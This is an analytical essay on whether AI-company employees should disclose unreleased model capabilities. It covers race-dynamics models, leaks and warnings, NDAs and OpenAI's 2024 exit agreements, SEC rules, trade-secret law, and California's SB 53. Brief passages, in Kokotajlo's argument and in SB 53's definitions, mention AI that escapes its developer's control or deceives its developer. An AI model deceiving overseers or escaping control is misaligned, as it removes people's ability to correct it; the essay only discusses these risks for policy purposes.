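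If both teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 0.5. The other team can match that only by taking no precautions at all, and then winning would mean certain disaster, which is no better for it than losing. So the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead, but any higher level would give the other team a reason to compete. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is ⅓, so the leader's average safety level is ⅓ and the probability of disaster is about 67%.

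If capability can range from 0 to 4, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains so little from lowering its safety that it chooses complete safety, and the probability of disaster is zero. With public information, the leader chooses complete safety only when its lead is at least 1. Its lead is smaller than that about 44% of the time, and the overall probability of disaster is about 23%.

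In these two cases information looks plainly harmful. But they compare knowing everything with knowing nothing, and an AI company that reads a leak about its rival already knows how good its own models are. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability | Enmity | Neither team knows anything | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
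|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Full | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 4 | Full | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 1 | Half | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | Half | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A leak moves the teams from the fourth column to the fifth. In the top row this doesn't change the risk, because all the extra danger came from each team learning about itself. In the second row it nearly triples the risk, and in the third it lowers it. The model therefore supports the claim that news about a rival is dangerous mainly when skill matters a lot or when the teams badly want each other to fail, which is narrower than the model's best-known conclusion.

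Disclosure changes which teams take risks. When capabilities are private, a team cuts corners only if it knows it is weak, and it can then win only against a rival that is also weak. Even two very strong teams will cut corners once capabilities are public, if their capabilities are close.

### What changes when luck matters

In that model a team that is ahead by a hair always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. Their competitors are states, and each state's performance *k* is again its capability minus its safety level, but a better performance only makes winning more likely:

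P(state 1 wins) = e^(*m*·*k*₁) / (e^(*m*·*k*₁) + e^(*m*·*k*₂))

They call the number *m* decisiveness. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1, about 77% when *m* is 6, and practically always when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

When luck plays a larger part in the race, public information often makes it safer. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners. But if a small advantage barely changes who wins, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the reduced competition between distant rivals matters more. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The danger grows in all cases if the loser's carelessness can also cause the disaster,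 because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for something that works at all. AI is hard to place, because companies mostly improve on existing models, which suggests high decisiveness, but a small lead has not settled much so far. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the lead on its index of model capabilities has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. On that evidence, letting rivals see each other's capabilities might well calm them down. But if AI starts to do most AI research, a lead of a few weeks could become permanent, and the more alarming case in their model would apply.

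The historical examples are too few and too complicated to test the theory, but they illustrate it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this and began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if the boast had been true and the Soviets had proved it. Sputnik illustrates the case where rivals really are close. The Soviets launched it in full view in October 1957, and the Americans rushed their own delayed programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later. Vague hints about AI could have an effect like that of Khrushchev's boast, because an employee who says only that something astonishing is coming may frighten competitors without telling them anything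 they can check.

Both models also treat the race as a single decision. Real companies watch each other for years, and can agree to slow down if each can see whether the other is keeping its word. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises an economic model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the sooner a firm notices that its rival has stopped, the less the race can continue past the point where both would want to stop.

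A leak is a poor substitute for that kind of visibility. It exposes one company on one occasion, and a competitor who reads it still can't tell what the company will do next month. The economists' results support regular disclosure by every company more strongly than they support an employee's decision to reveal one model.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race and what had happened in earlier rounds shaped their choices. Once those were taken into account, their general appetite for risk did not predict what they chose. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of a simple game, but it fits the worry that a company may become reckless when it learns that it is losing.

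### When a safety warning is also news of progress

Employees who reveal a dangerous ability in their company's model also show competitors how capable the model is, even if they have no wish to help them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it alerted defenders to the work they had to do, but also showed OpenAI how far it had got. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

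*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders who see the warning take precautions. A competitor who sees it learns that rushing is more dangerous than it thought, but also that the laboratory has probably made progress, which makes catching up more valuable. If the added value of catching up outweighs the added danger, the competitor sometimes speeds up.

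The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. In Ding's worked example, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of the others. The competitor knows this and gives warnings less weight, but still speeds up after about 61% of them.

The outcome in the example improves a lot when the laboratory can also warn defenders through a confidential channel, without the competitor noticing. The confidential channel reaches fewer defenders, but the competitor now speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, more laboratories of both kinds report, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. These figures depend on invented inputs and on the channel being leak-proof, so the size of the improvement means little. But if some laboratories stay silent for fear of helping a rival, they will disclose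 some of what they know through a private channel.

Ding also shows that if a company's only reward for a voluntary warning is a lower risk of an accident, the warning must lower that risk, because the company would not otherwise help a competitor by giving it. The same is not true of leaks. An employee who leaks doesn't bear the company's commercial loss and may have other reasons to speak, so the leak could do more harm than good. And if employees leak about advanced and ordinary projects alike, competitors have no reason to discount what they hear, and in Ding's example they would speed up every time.

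Whether this happened in the Mythos case is unclear. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme that gives trusted security experts access to its models. But the programme had been running since February, and Ding concedes that the public record can't show that the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

### How fast rivals really follow

Reasoning models are the best test, because the public learned of the same breakthrough first from a leak and then from a product. The Q* rumour came ten months before OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. Two months after that release, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model, which *Reasoning Revealed* describes as comparable to OpenAI's preview. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, and it performed about as well as o1, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek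 R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

DeepSeek's preview therefore came a year after the leak but only two months after the product. Competitors seem to have gained more from a working model they could test, and from customers asking for something similar, than from a rumour about the project. OpenAI did not have to publish its method for this to happen. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that o1 improved because of a new way of training and did not need much more computing power, which is the sort of advance a rival with fewer chips can copy.

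But two months is very little time to build such a model from nothing, so DeepSeek had probably begun earlier. Nobody outside the company knows whether the rumour influenced its work. This case suggests that a company reveals much more by releasing a model than an employee does by mentioning it, though one case can't settle how dangerous leaks are.

The planned announcement date also limits a leak's effect on the race. If the company is going to announce the model in six weeks, a leak now gives a rival at most a six-week head start. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, so six weeks would not close the gap. A rival gains much more if the company plans to keep the model to itself for a year, but the public also has the most to gain from a leak in that case.

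Rivals may already know what an unreleased model can do. Buck writes that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears the best gossip about one company from friends at another. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally" between companies whose staff live in the same area. If so, a newspaper story about an unreleased model may give competitors almost no new information, even if it tells the public a lot.

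This argument can be taken too far. Buck also thinks that rather few secrets are known across frontier companies but not publicly, and he has heard that OpenAI's staff wrongly assumed that other companies knew how it was training its reasoning models. An employee who thinks "everybody knows this" may be making the same mistake. The argument is strongest for a model's existence, timing and rough abilities, which spread easily as gossip. It is weakest for training methods, because they are hard to pass on accurately in casual conversation, and a competitor that has heard the rumour may still badly want the details.

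### The case that secrecy is the greater danger

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has also proposed transparency rules with the policy writer Dean Ball, thinks secrecy is the risk and disclosure the safe option, the opposite of the view taken so far. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he considers a company that builds artificial general intelligence, AI as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work, and hides it from the public and even from most of its own staff.

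Kokotajlo's main worry is that the company would lose control of the AI. Only a small group would be able to check whether it had the intended goals, and those people would be busy, loyal to the project and inclined to believe it was going well. Most experts who might spot a mistake would not know there was anything to check. If the group kept control, a handful of people would hold enormous power that nobody else had agreed to give them.

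He also rejects the racing argument. He once believed that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but came to think they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from the American public.

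Bostrom points out that developers get constant feedback about whether their AI is capable and much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside criticism should therefore improve safety more than performance. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that secrecy between companies can also do harm, because if one company keeps a safety technique to itself, others may waste months rediscovering it or release models that the technique would have made safer.

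The claim about racing is weaker because companies don't always go as fast as they can. OpenAI delayed Astra, and Anthropic delayed training a recent model. Such companies could also choose to speed up, and the Navier–Stokes episode shows that it may take little news to prompt them. The argument about spies is also limited, because a government that steals a secret may not pass it to every company in the country, and it learns nothing from spies about a rival it isn't watching.

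Another objection is that competitors want some of the details that outside experts need to find mistakes, such as how the company trained the model and what went wrong. Kokotajlo could reply that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm of a somewhat closer race. A better response is to give the public and outside researchers different information. The public can judge whether a company should be building such a system if they know that it exists, roughly what it can do and what the company plans. A few dozen outside researchers could examine the training under a confidentiality agreement. This would address most of his worry about mistakes but much less of his worry about power, because someone still has to choose the researchers.

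Buck mentions Kokotajlo's proposal as an extreme form of transparency and thinks the political will for it does not exist. That may be right, but the underlying argument doesn't depend on complete openness. The argument is that a company that wants to keep a powerful model secret should have to explain who, apart from its own staff, is checking it.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Restricted disclosure is easiest to defend when attackers could use the information directly. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, private messages and software updates secure. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

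According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December. They said they had limited who could access the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

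An employee who published details of how to break a widely used encryption method could do irreversible harm. Attackers could start using the details at once, while replacing the method would take years because it is built into many devices and programs. Attackers can also store encrypted messages today and read them once they know how. Even if they learned only which method was affected, they would know where to aim their own AI models. The public could do very little with the details, since ordinary users can't repair an encryption method themselves.

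Very little of this applies to the bare fact that AI models can now find such weaknesses. That fact is public, and it gives banks, software companies and governments a reason to prepare replacements. It may also encourage attackers to look for them with AI too, but if it were secret, only the people the companies chose to tell would have a reason to hurry.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the case for careful disclosure but not for slowing down. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If other people will find the same weaknesses, a pause mostly delays the defenders. This argument is weaker if the others are several years behind, because a pause might then do little harm. But AI companies have usually been only a few months apart, so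 secrecy gives only a short time, which somebody has to use to design and install something better.

It also matters who receives the warning. The National Security Agency protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses left unfixed. If the companies tell the agency but not the people who write encryption standards and maintain the software, they could keep the details from criminals and still leave everyone exposed.

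## What contracts and the law forbid

Even if an employee concludes that a disclosure would do more good than harm, two contract terms and two bodies of law could forbid it. The table lists the NDA first because it applies to nearly everyone, while securities law matters mainly when the information could move a share price. The table describes American law because most frontier companies outside China are American.

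| Restriction | What it covers | How long it lasts | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Almost anything the company has not published | Usually beyond the end of the job, often with no end date | Dismissal, damages, a court order to stop |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, even if it rests on public facts | As long as the contract specifies, sometimes for life | Damages, loss of severance pay, and at OpenAI until 2024 a threat to equity |
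| Trade-secret law | Information that is valuable because it is secret | Until the secret is out | Damages, tripled in the worst cases, and prison for theft |
| Securities law | Trading on material non-public information, or tipping off somebody who trades | Until the information is public or no longer matters | Up to 20 years in prison, and civil penalties of up to three times the profit |

### The non-disclosure agreement

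Employees normally sign an NDA when they join. Companies tend to define confidential information so broadly that it includes all five classes of capability information, from a launch date to a training method. If the company hasn't published a piece of information, the NDA probably covers it, even if it isn't valuable or dangerous.

The most likely penalty is dismissal. American employers can dismiss most staff without giving a reason, so a company does not have to prove in court that an employee broke the agreement. Former employees have no job to lose, but the company can sue them.

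Few people in the technology industry have risked breaking a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) to expose wrongdoing. The law professor Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Christopher Wylie as one of the first. Wylie revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles, and several federal inquiries followed. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose.

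### OpenAI's exit agreement

A non-disparagement clause restricts opinions as well as secrets. Suppose a former employee reads a company's published system card and writes that the safety tests look rushed. The criticism reveals nothing confidential, so it doesn't break an NDA, but it does break a promise never to criticise the company.

Employees who sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, usually do so when they leave, in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI's staff received much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes theirs to keep) in stages. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI instead made departing employees choose between keeping their vested equity and being free to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life, and Piper wrote that even admitting it existed would violate it. Anyone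 who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

Vox obtained documents in which OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign a release. In one letter, OpenAI gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In at least two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee found a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn shares into cash. OpenAI could therefore make somebody's equity almost useless without cancelling it. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

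Most people signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused when he resigned in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing kept him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing what he knew about its models.

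OpenAI backed down within a week. On 18 May Sam Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Four days later Vox published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide power to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading every clause, so his signature does not prove he knew about that power. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, and his declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

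On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most of those who had agreed to it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it did not release anyone whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

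Outsiders could not easily tell which former OpenAI employees were free to speak. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release from non-disparagement agreements, and that anyone still bound by one could not mention it. It invited former employees who were free of such agreements to say so, which would let readers draw their own conclusions about the others.

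OpenAI's agreement may never have been enforceable. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* includes an argument that general contract law requires both sides to give something, and OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned. The person who made the argument had not seen the contracts or researched California law. Even if the argument was right, an employee with a week to decide and most of their family's savings at stake could not safely rely on it.

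### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling it about a possible violation of securities law. This prohibition, Rule 21F-17, explicitly includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It also protects employees of private companies. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid a $10 million penalty over employment agreements that made no exception for reports to the SEC, and over releases that departing staff had to sign to receive deferred pay.

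In June 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. They then wrote to the agency's chair on 1 July. ThePrint reports that their main allegations included that employees needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing information to federal regulators and that the non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing an NDA.

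If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI made staff ask permission before approaching the SEC. This was a more serious legal problem for the company than the threat to former employees' equity, because a company can argue that a former employee freely accepted a limit on criticism, but it can't defend a restriction on approaching the SEC that way.

Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that the SEC told reporters it does not comment on whistleblower submissions.

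### Anthropic's clauses and the agreements of 2026

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish said that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

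The statement also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. A critic replied that the agreements clearly forbade it. In a follow-up, McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential clauses, and said the company would still honour its mutual agreements.

*Neel Nanda's Shortform* describes how Nanda left Anthropic in 2022 after six months and signed a concealed non-disparagement clause in return for a cash payment. Nanda's earlier pay was not under threat, and Anthropic later released Nanda from the clause on request. This was much milder than what OpenAI did, but the public was equally unable to see that a former employee had promised not to criticise the company. Nanda also wrote of undervaluing the ability to speak freely and not seriously considering turning down the money.

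It is harder to establish what staff sign in 2026, because the companies mostly keep employment contracts private and publish policies instead. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. In presenting the policy, OpenAI confirms staff's right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the whistleblower-support group AIWI judged it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier company.

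Other companies promise less. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies on whether they state explicitly that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. One received full marks, two received 7 out of 10, and five received zero. A zero may mean only that the company has published nothing, but its employees still have no written assurance to point to.

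Former OpenAI employees seem able to criticise the company in public. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left in July 2026 and posted the next morning that frontier AI companies were overvalued. Ho advised former colleagues to sell shares if they could, while still holding about $700,000 of OpenAI equity that could not be sold until after the company went public (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*). One case proves little about the contracts, and a former employee with unsold equity has a financial reason to keep quiet whatever their contract allows.

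OpenAI could also go back on its 2024 promise. As Bullock and Arnold observe, the promise did not change the law that had let OpenAI propose such terms, and any other AI company could still propose them.

### Why critics separate secrecy from silence

Companies have good reasons for NDAs besides keeping plans from competitors. Without NDAs, managers would probably restrict projects to much smaller groups, so fewer employees would learn enough to notice a danger. NDAs also protect information that belongs to others, such as a customer's data or details of a software flaw that a partner has not yet fixed.

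According to The Information, several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied to stop legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets could get out. Bullock and Arnold accept that a badly drafted law could let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a rival and call it whistleblowing. They think a law can avoid this by protecting reports to suitable officials, which would not require giving up NDAs.

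Companies can also defend non-disparagement clauses. People who leave on bad terms may have a one-sided view of what happened, and the company often can't correct them without revealing private details. A mutual clause also protects the employee, who may be looking for another job. This defense is strongest for ordinary disputes over a dismissal, which are mostly what these clauses are for.

The case for a non-disparagement clause is much weaker when the subject is whether a company builds AI safely. An NDA already protects the company's secrets, so the clause only adds a ban on criticism that reveals no secrets. It also distorts what the public hears. Suppose ten researchers leave a company, six of them satisfied and four worried about its safety work. If all are free to speak, the public may hear from both groups. Under the clause, the public hears only the six favourable opinions and can't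 tell whether the other four are worried or have nothing to report. If the clause is secret, the public also doesn't know to discount the praise.

Agreements not to criticize a former employer matter most for people who go on to work in policy, research or government, where others rely on them for a frank opinion of that employer. A lawmaker could therefore leave NDAs largely alone and still ban companies from paying for silence about safety, particularly with equity the employee has already earned.

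### Trade secrets and the right to report a crime

Trade-secret law applies even to an employee who never signed anything. The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. A new training method almost certainly qualifies. An unreleased model's test scores may qualify if a rival could use them to plan its own work, while an engineer's remark that the model "feels smarter" probably doesn't.

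A company that wins a trade secret case can recover its losses and any unfair gain the other side made. If the employee acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. Theft of a trade secret is also a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically. That requirement fits an engineer who takes files to a competitor much better than one who warns an official.

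The same statute gives employees immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The suspicion doesn't have to prove correct. Companies must mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement, or refer there to a policy that does. Otherwise, they can't recover the extra damages or their legal fees from that employee.

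The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or the public. It protects only against trade-secret claims, so an employee who relies on it and loses their job may need a separate law to get the job back.

### When a dangerous model breaks no law

Both the trade-secret immunity and the SEC's rule depend on a suspected violation of law. An employee who is worried only that a model is too capable may have no violation to report.

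Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose own tests find that its new model, with some coaxing, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company is in a hurry, so it adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get round, and it misrepresents the test results in public. An employee reports all this confidentially to a government agency, and the company fires them. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have any legal remedy.

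The law treats the two problems in the example, possible deception of investors and a dangerous model, differently. If the company misled investors about its tests, it may have broken securities law, and the employee could report that to the SEC under the protection of Rule 21F-17. If the company had said nothing about the tests, the model would be just as dangerous, but the employee would have no false statement to report and possibly no other violation either.

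Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body beforehand, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. Federal government employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if they don't identify a broken law, but that protection does not cover employees of private companies. Most state laws require a violation, and New York is the exception they name. Newer AI statutes such as California's SB 53 fill part of the gap.

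An employee in this position can reduce the risk by revealing less. Telling an official that a model can break into hospital networks gives away fewer trade secrets than handing over the test files, and it may be enough for the official to start asking questions. It would still break most NDAs, so the employee would be wise to see a lawyer first. The statute's immunity for talking to a lawyer also depends on a suspected violation, so the employee should at first describe the problem to the lawyer without technical secrets.

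### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above the offering price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). From then on, anything an employee knew about an unreleased model could also be material non-public information. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, but the company and its staff must still follow securities law.

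Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter. If an unreleased model has a 30% chance of reaching customers this year and would then raise the company's value by 20%, the expected gain is about 6%. There is no fixed threshold, but most investors would want to know about a gain of that size.

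Axios published its report on unreleased models five days after the listing. It was already public by then that Anthropic had a stronger model, but the claim that many employees thought such models could not be released safely could well be material, since it bears on future sales.

An employee who knows something material must not trade Anthropic's shares on it. The ban can extend to shares in a supplier or competitor, since the Supreme Court has held that using an employer's confidential information to trade another company's shares can be fraud. The ban therefore also affects staff at unlisted AI companies.

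Passing the information on is illegal if the employee does it for a personal benefit and the recipient trades. Giving the information to a friend or relative as a gift counts as a personal benefit. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former insurance executive had told the analyst Raymond Dirks about a huge fraud at his old company, and Dirks's clients sold their shares before the news came out. The Supreme Court ruled that Dirks had not broken insider-trading law, because the executive had wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing from it. By that reasoning, an employee who talks to a reporter only to warn the public is probably not guilty of tipping, though the company can still dismiss them for breaking the NDA. Their defence would look much weaker if they had sold shares the day before.

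Another rule, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), limits what the company can say. If a senior official gives material information to selected investors or analysts, the company must publish it at the same time, or promptly afterwards if the disclosure was unintentional. An executive can no longer safely tell a few fund managers how good the next model is. The company can still brief people who agree to keep the information confidential, such as outside evaluators. A leak by an employee in breach of their duty does not violate the regulation, because the employee is not speaking for the company. However, Nasdaq can press a listed company to respond to rumours that move its share price, so a leak may be more likely to produce an official answer than before the listing.

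Staff share sales create a further problem, because Anthropic's employees routinely work with models that investors have not seen. According to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026), employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. In July, The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* reported that the company was considering making all employees sell through preset plans. In such a plan, the employee fixes the dates, amounts or prices of sales in advance, so that inside knowledge gained later can't influence them. Listed companies usually ask this only of executives and some finance and legal staff.

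茄子 (2026), in *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票*, summarises the original report in Chinese and says Anthropic wanted to restrict employees' share sales so that information could keep flowing freely among them after the listing. The alternative is to tell most employees less so that they can trade more freely, but that would leave fewer people able to recognise a dangerous model before its release.

A preset trading plan protects an employee only if they adopt it when they have no material non-public information, and somebody who uses the next model every day may struggle to identify such a time.

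## Reporting inside the company and to regulators

Employees who are worried about a model usually tell somebody at work first. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a reporter who has dealt with many whistleblowers writes that nearly all of them raised their concerns informally, usually more than once, and then tried an official channel before they approached the press or a legislator.

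Employees can normally report inside the company without breaking an NDA, but reporting to a government agency often would break it unless a whistleblower law overrides the contract. Which law applies depends on where the employee works and sometimes on their job. Laws written specifically for AI sometimes protect employees less than other laws do.

### What the companies promise

In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Transformer found that the policy was general and offered few specific guarantees, and noted that dismissed staff could lose large future payouts. Even the expanded version of January 2026 is only a promise that the company interprets and can rewrite, so it protects employees less than a right they can enforce in court.

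In October 2024, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing dangerous models, that staff could report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let reports about that officer's conduct go to the board. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish a fuller whistleblowing policy. The older channel is for breaches, and a company can build an alarming model without breaching its own policy, so an employee worried about what a model can do might not be able to use it.

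Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wants companies to publish how often staff use these channels and what happens to the reports. OpenAI had not agreed to do so by late 2025. Without this information, a new employee can't tell whether a company fixes the problems staff report or hides them. One company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their reporting systems.

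The other weakness is who receives the report. At OpenAI, reports went through the legal team, which would also have to respond for the company if a complaint became a dispute. If an engineer told a company lawyer that a model was dangerous and the company dismissed the engineer a month later, the legal team would help defend the dismissal, because its client is the company. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law and AI, warns that employees may keep quiet if the channel is run by in-house lawyers or by an executive they might want to report.

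A company still has good reasons to involve lawyers, who know which facts it must report to a government and are used to preserving evidence and keeping names confidential. It could keep them involved but have someone else, such as a committee of independent directors, read each report first.

### What SB 53 protects in California

California's SB 53 has given some of these internal channels a legal basis since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies rarely publish their computing totals, so outsiders disagree about who qualifies. LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI in January 2026, while METR also lists Google and Anthropic.

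The law gives its widest protection to a "covered employee", defined in the text at FindLaw as somebody "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model theft that leads to harm, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide. A broad reading would include everyone in information security, since they help prevent theft, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks.

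Covered employees may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

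- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

California's SB 53 covers unreleased models because the risks it addresses can come from developing or storing a model as well as from releasing it. Covered employees may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. According to the operative section at FindLaw, the company may not use a policy or contract to stop them, so an NDA can't block these reports.

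Every other employee has to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of a suspected violation of law to any government agency or to a superior. SB 53 placed new legal duties on AI companies, so section 1102.5 now covers more kinds of reports. It protects any employee who reports that a large developer has published a false account of its safety tests or ignored its own published safety framework.

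Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use to report anonymously. The company must tell the person who made the report each month how the investigation is going. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

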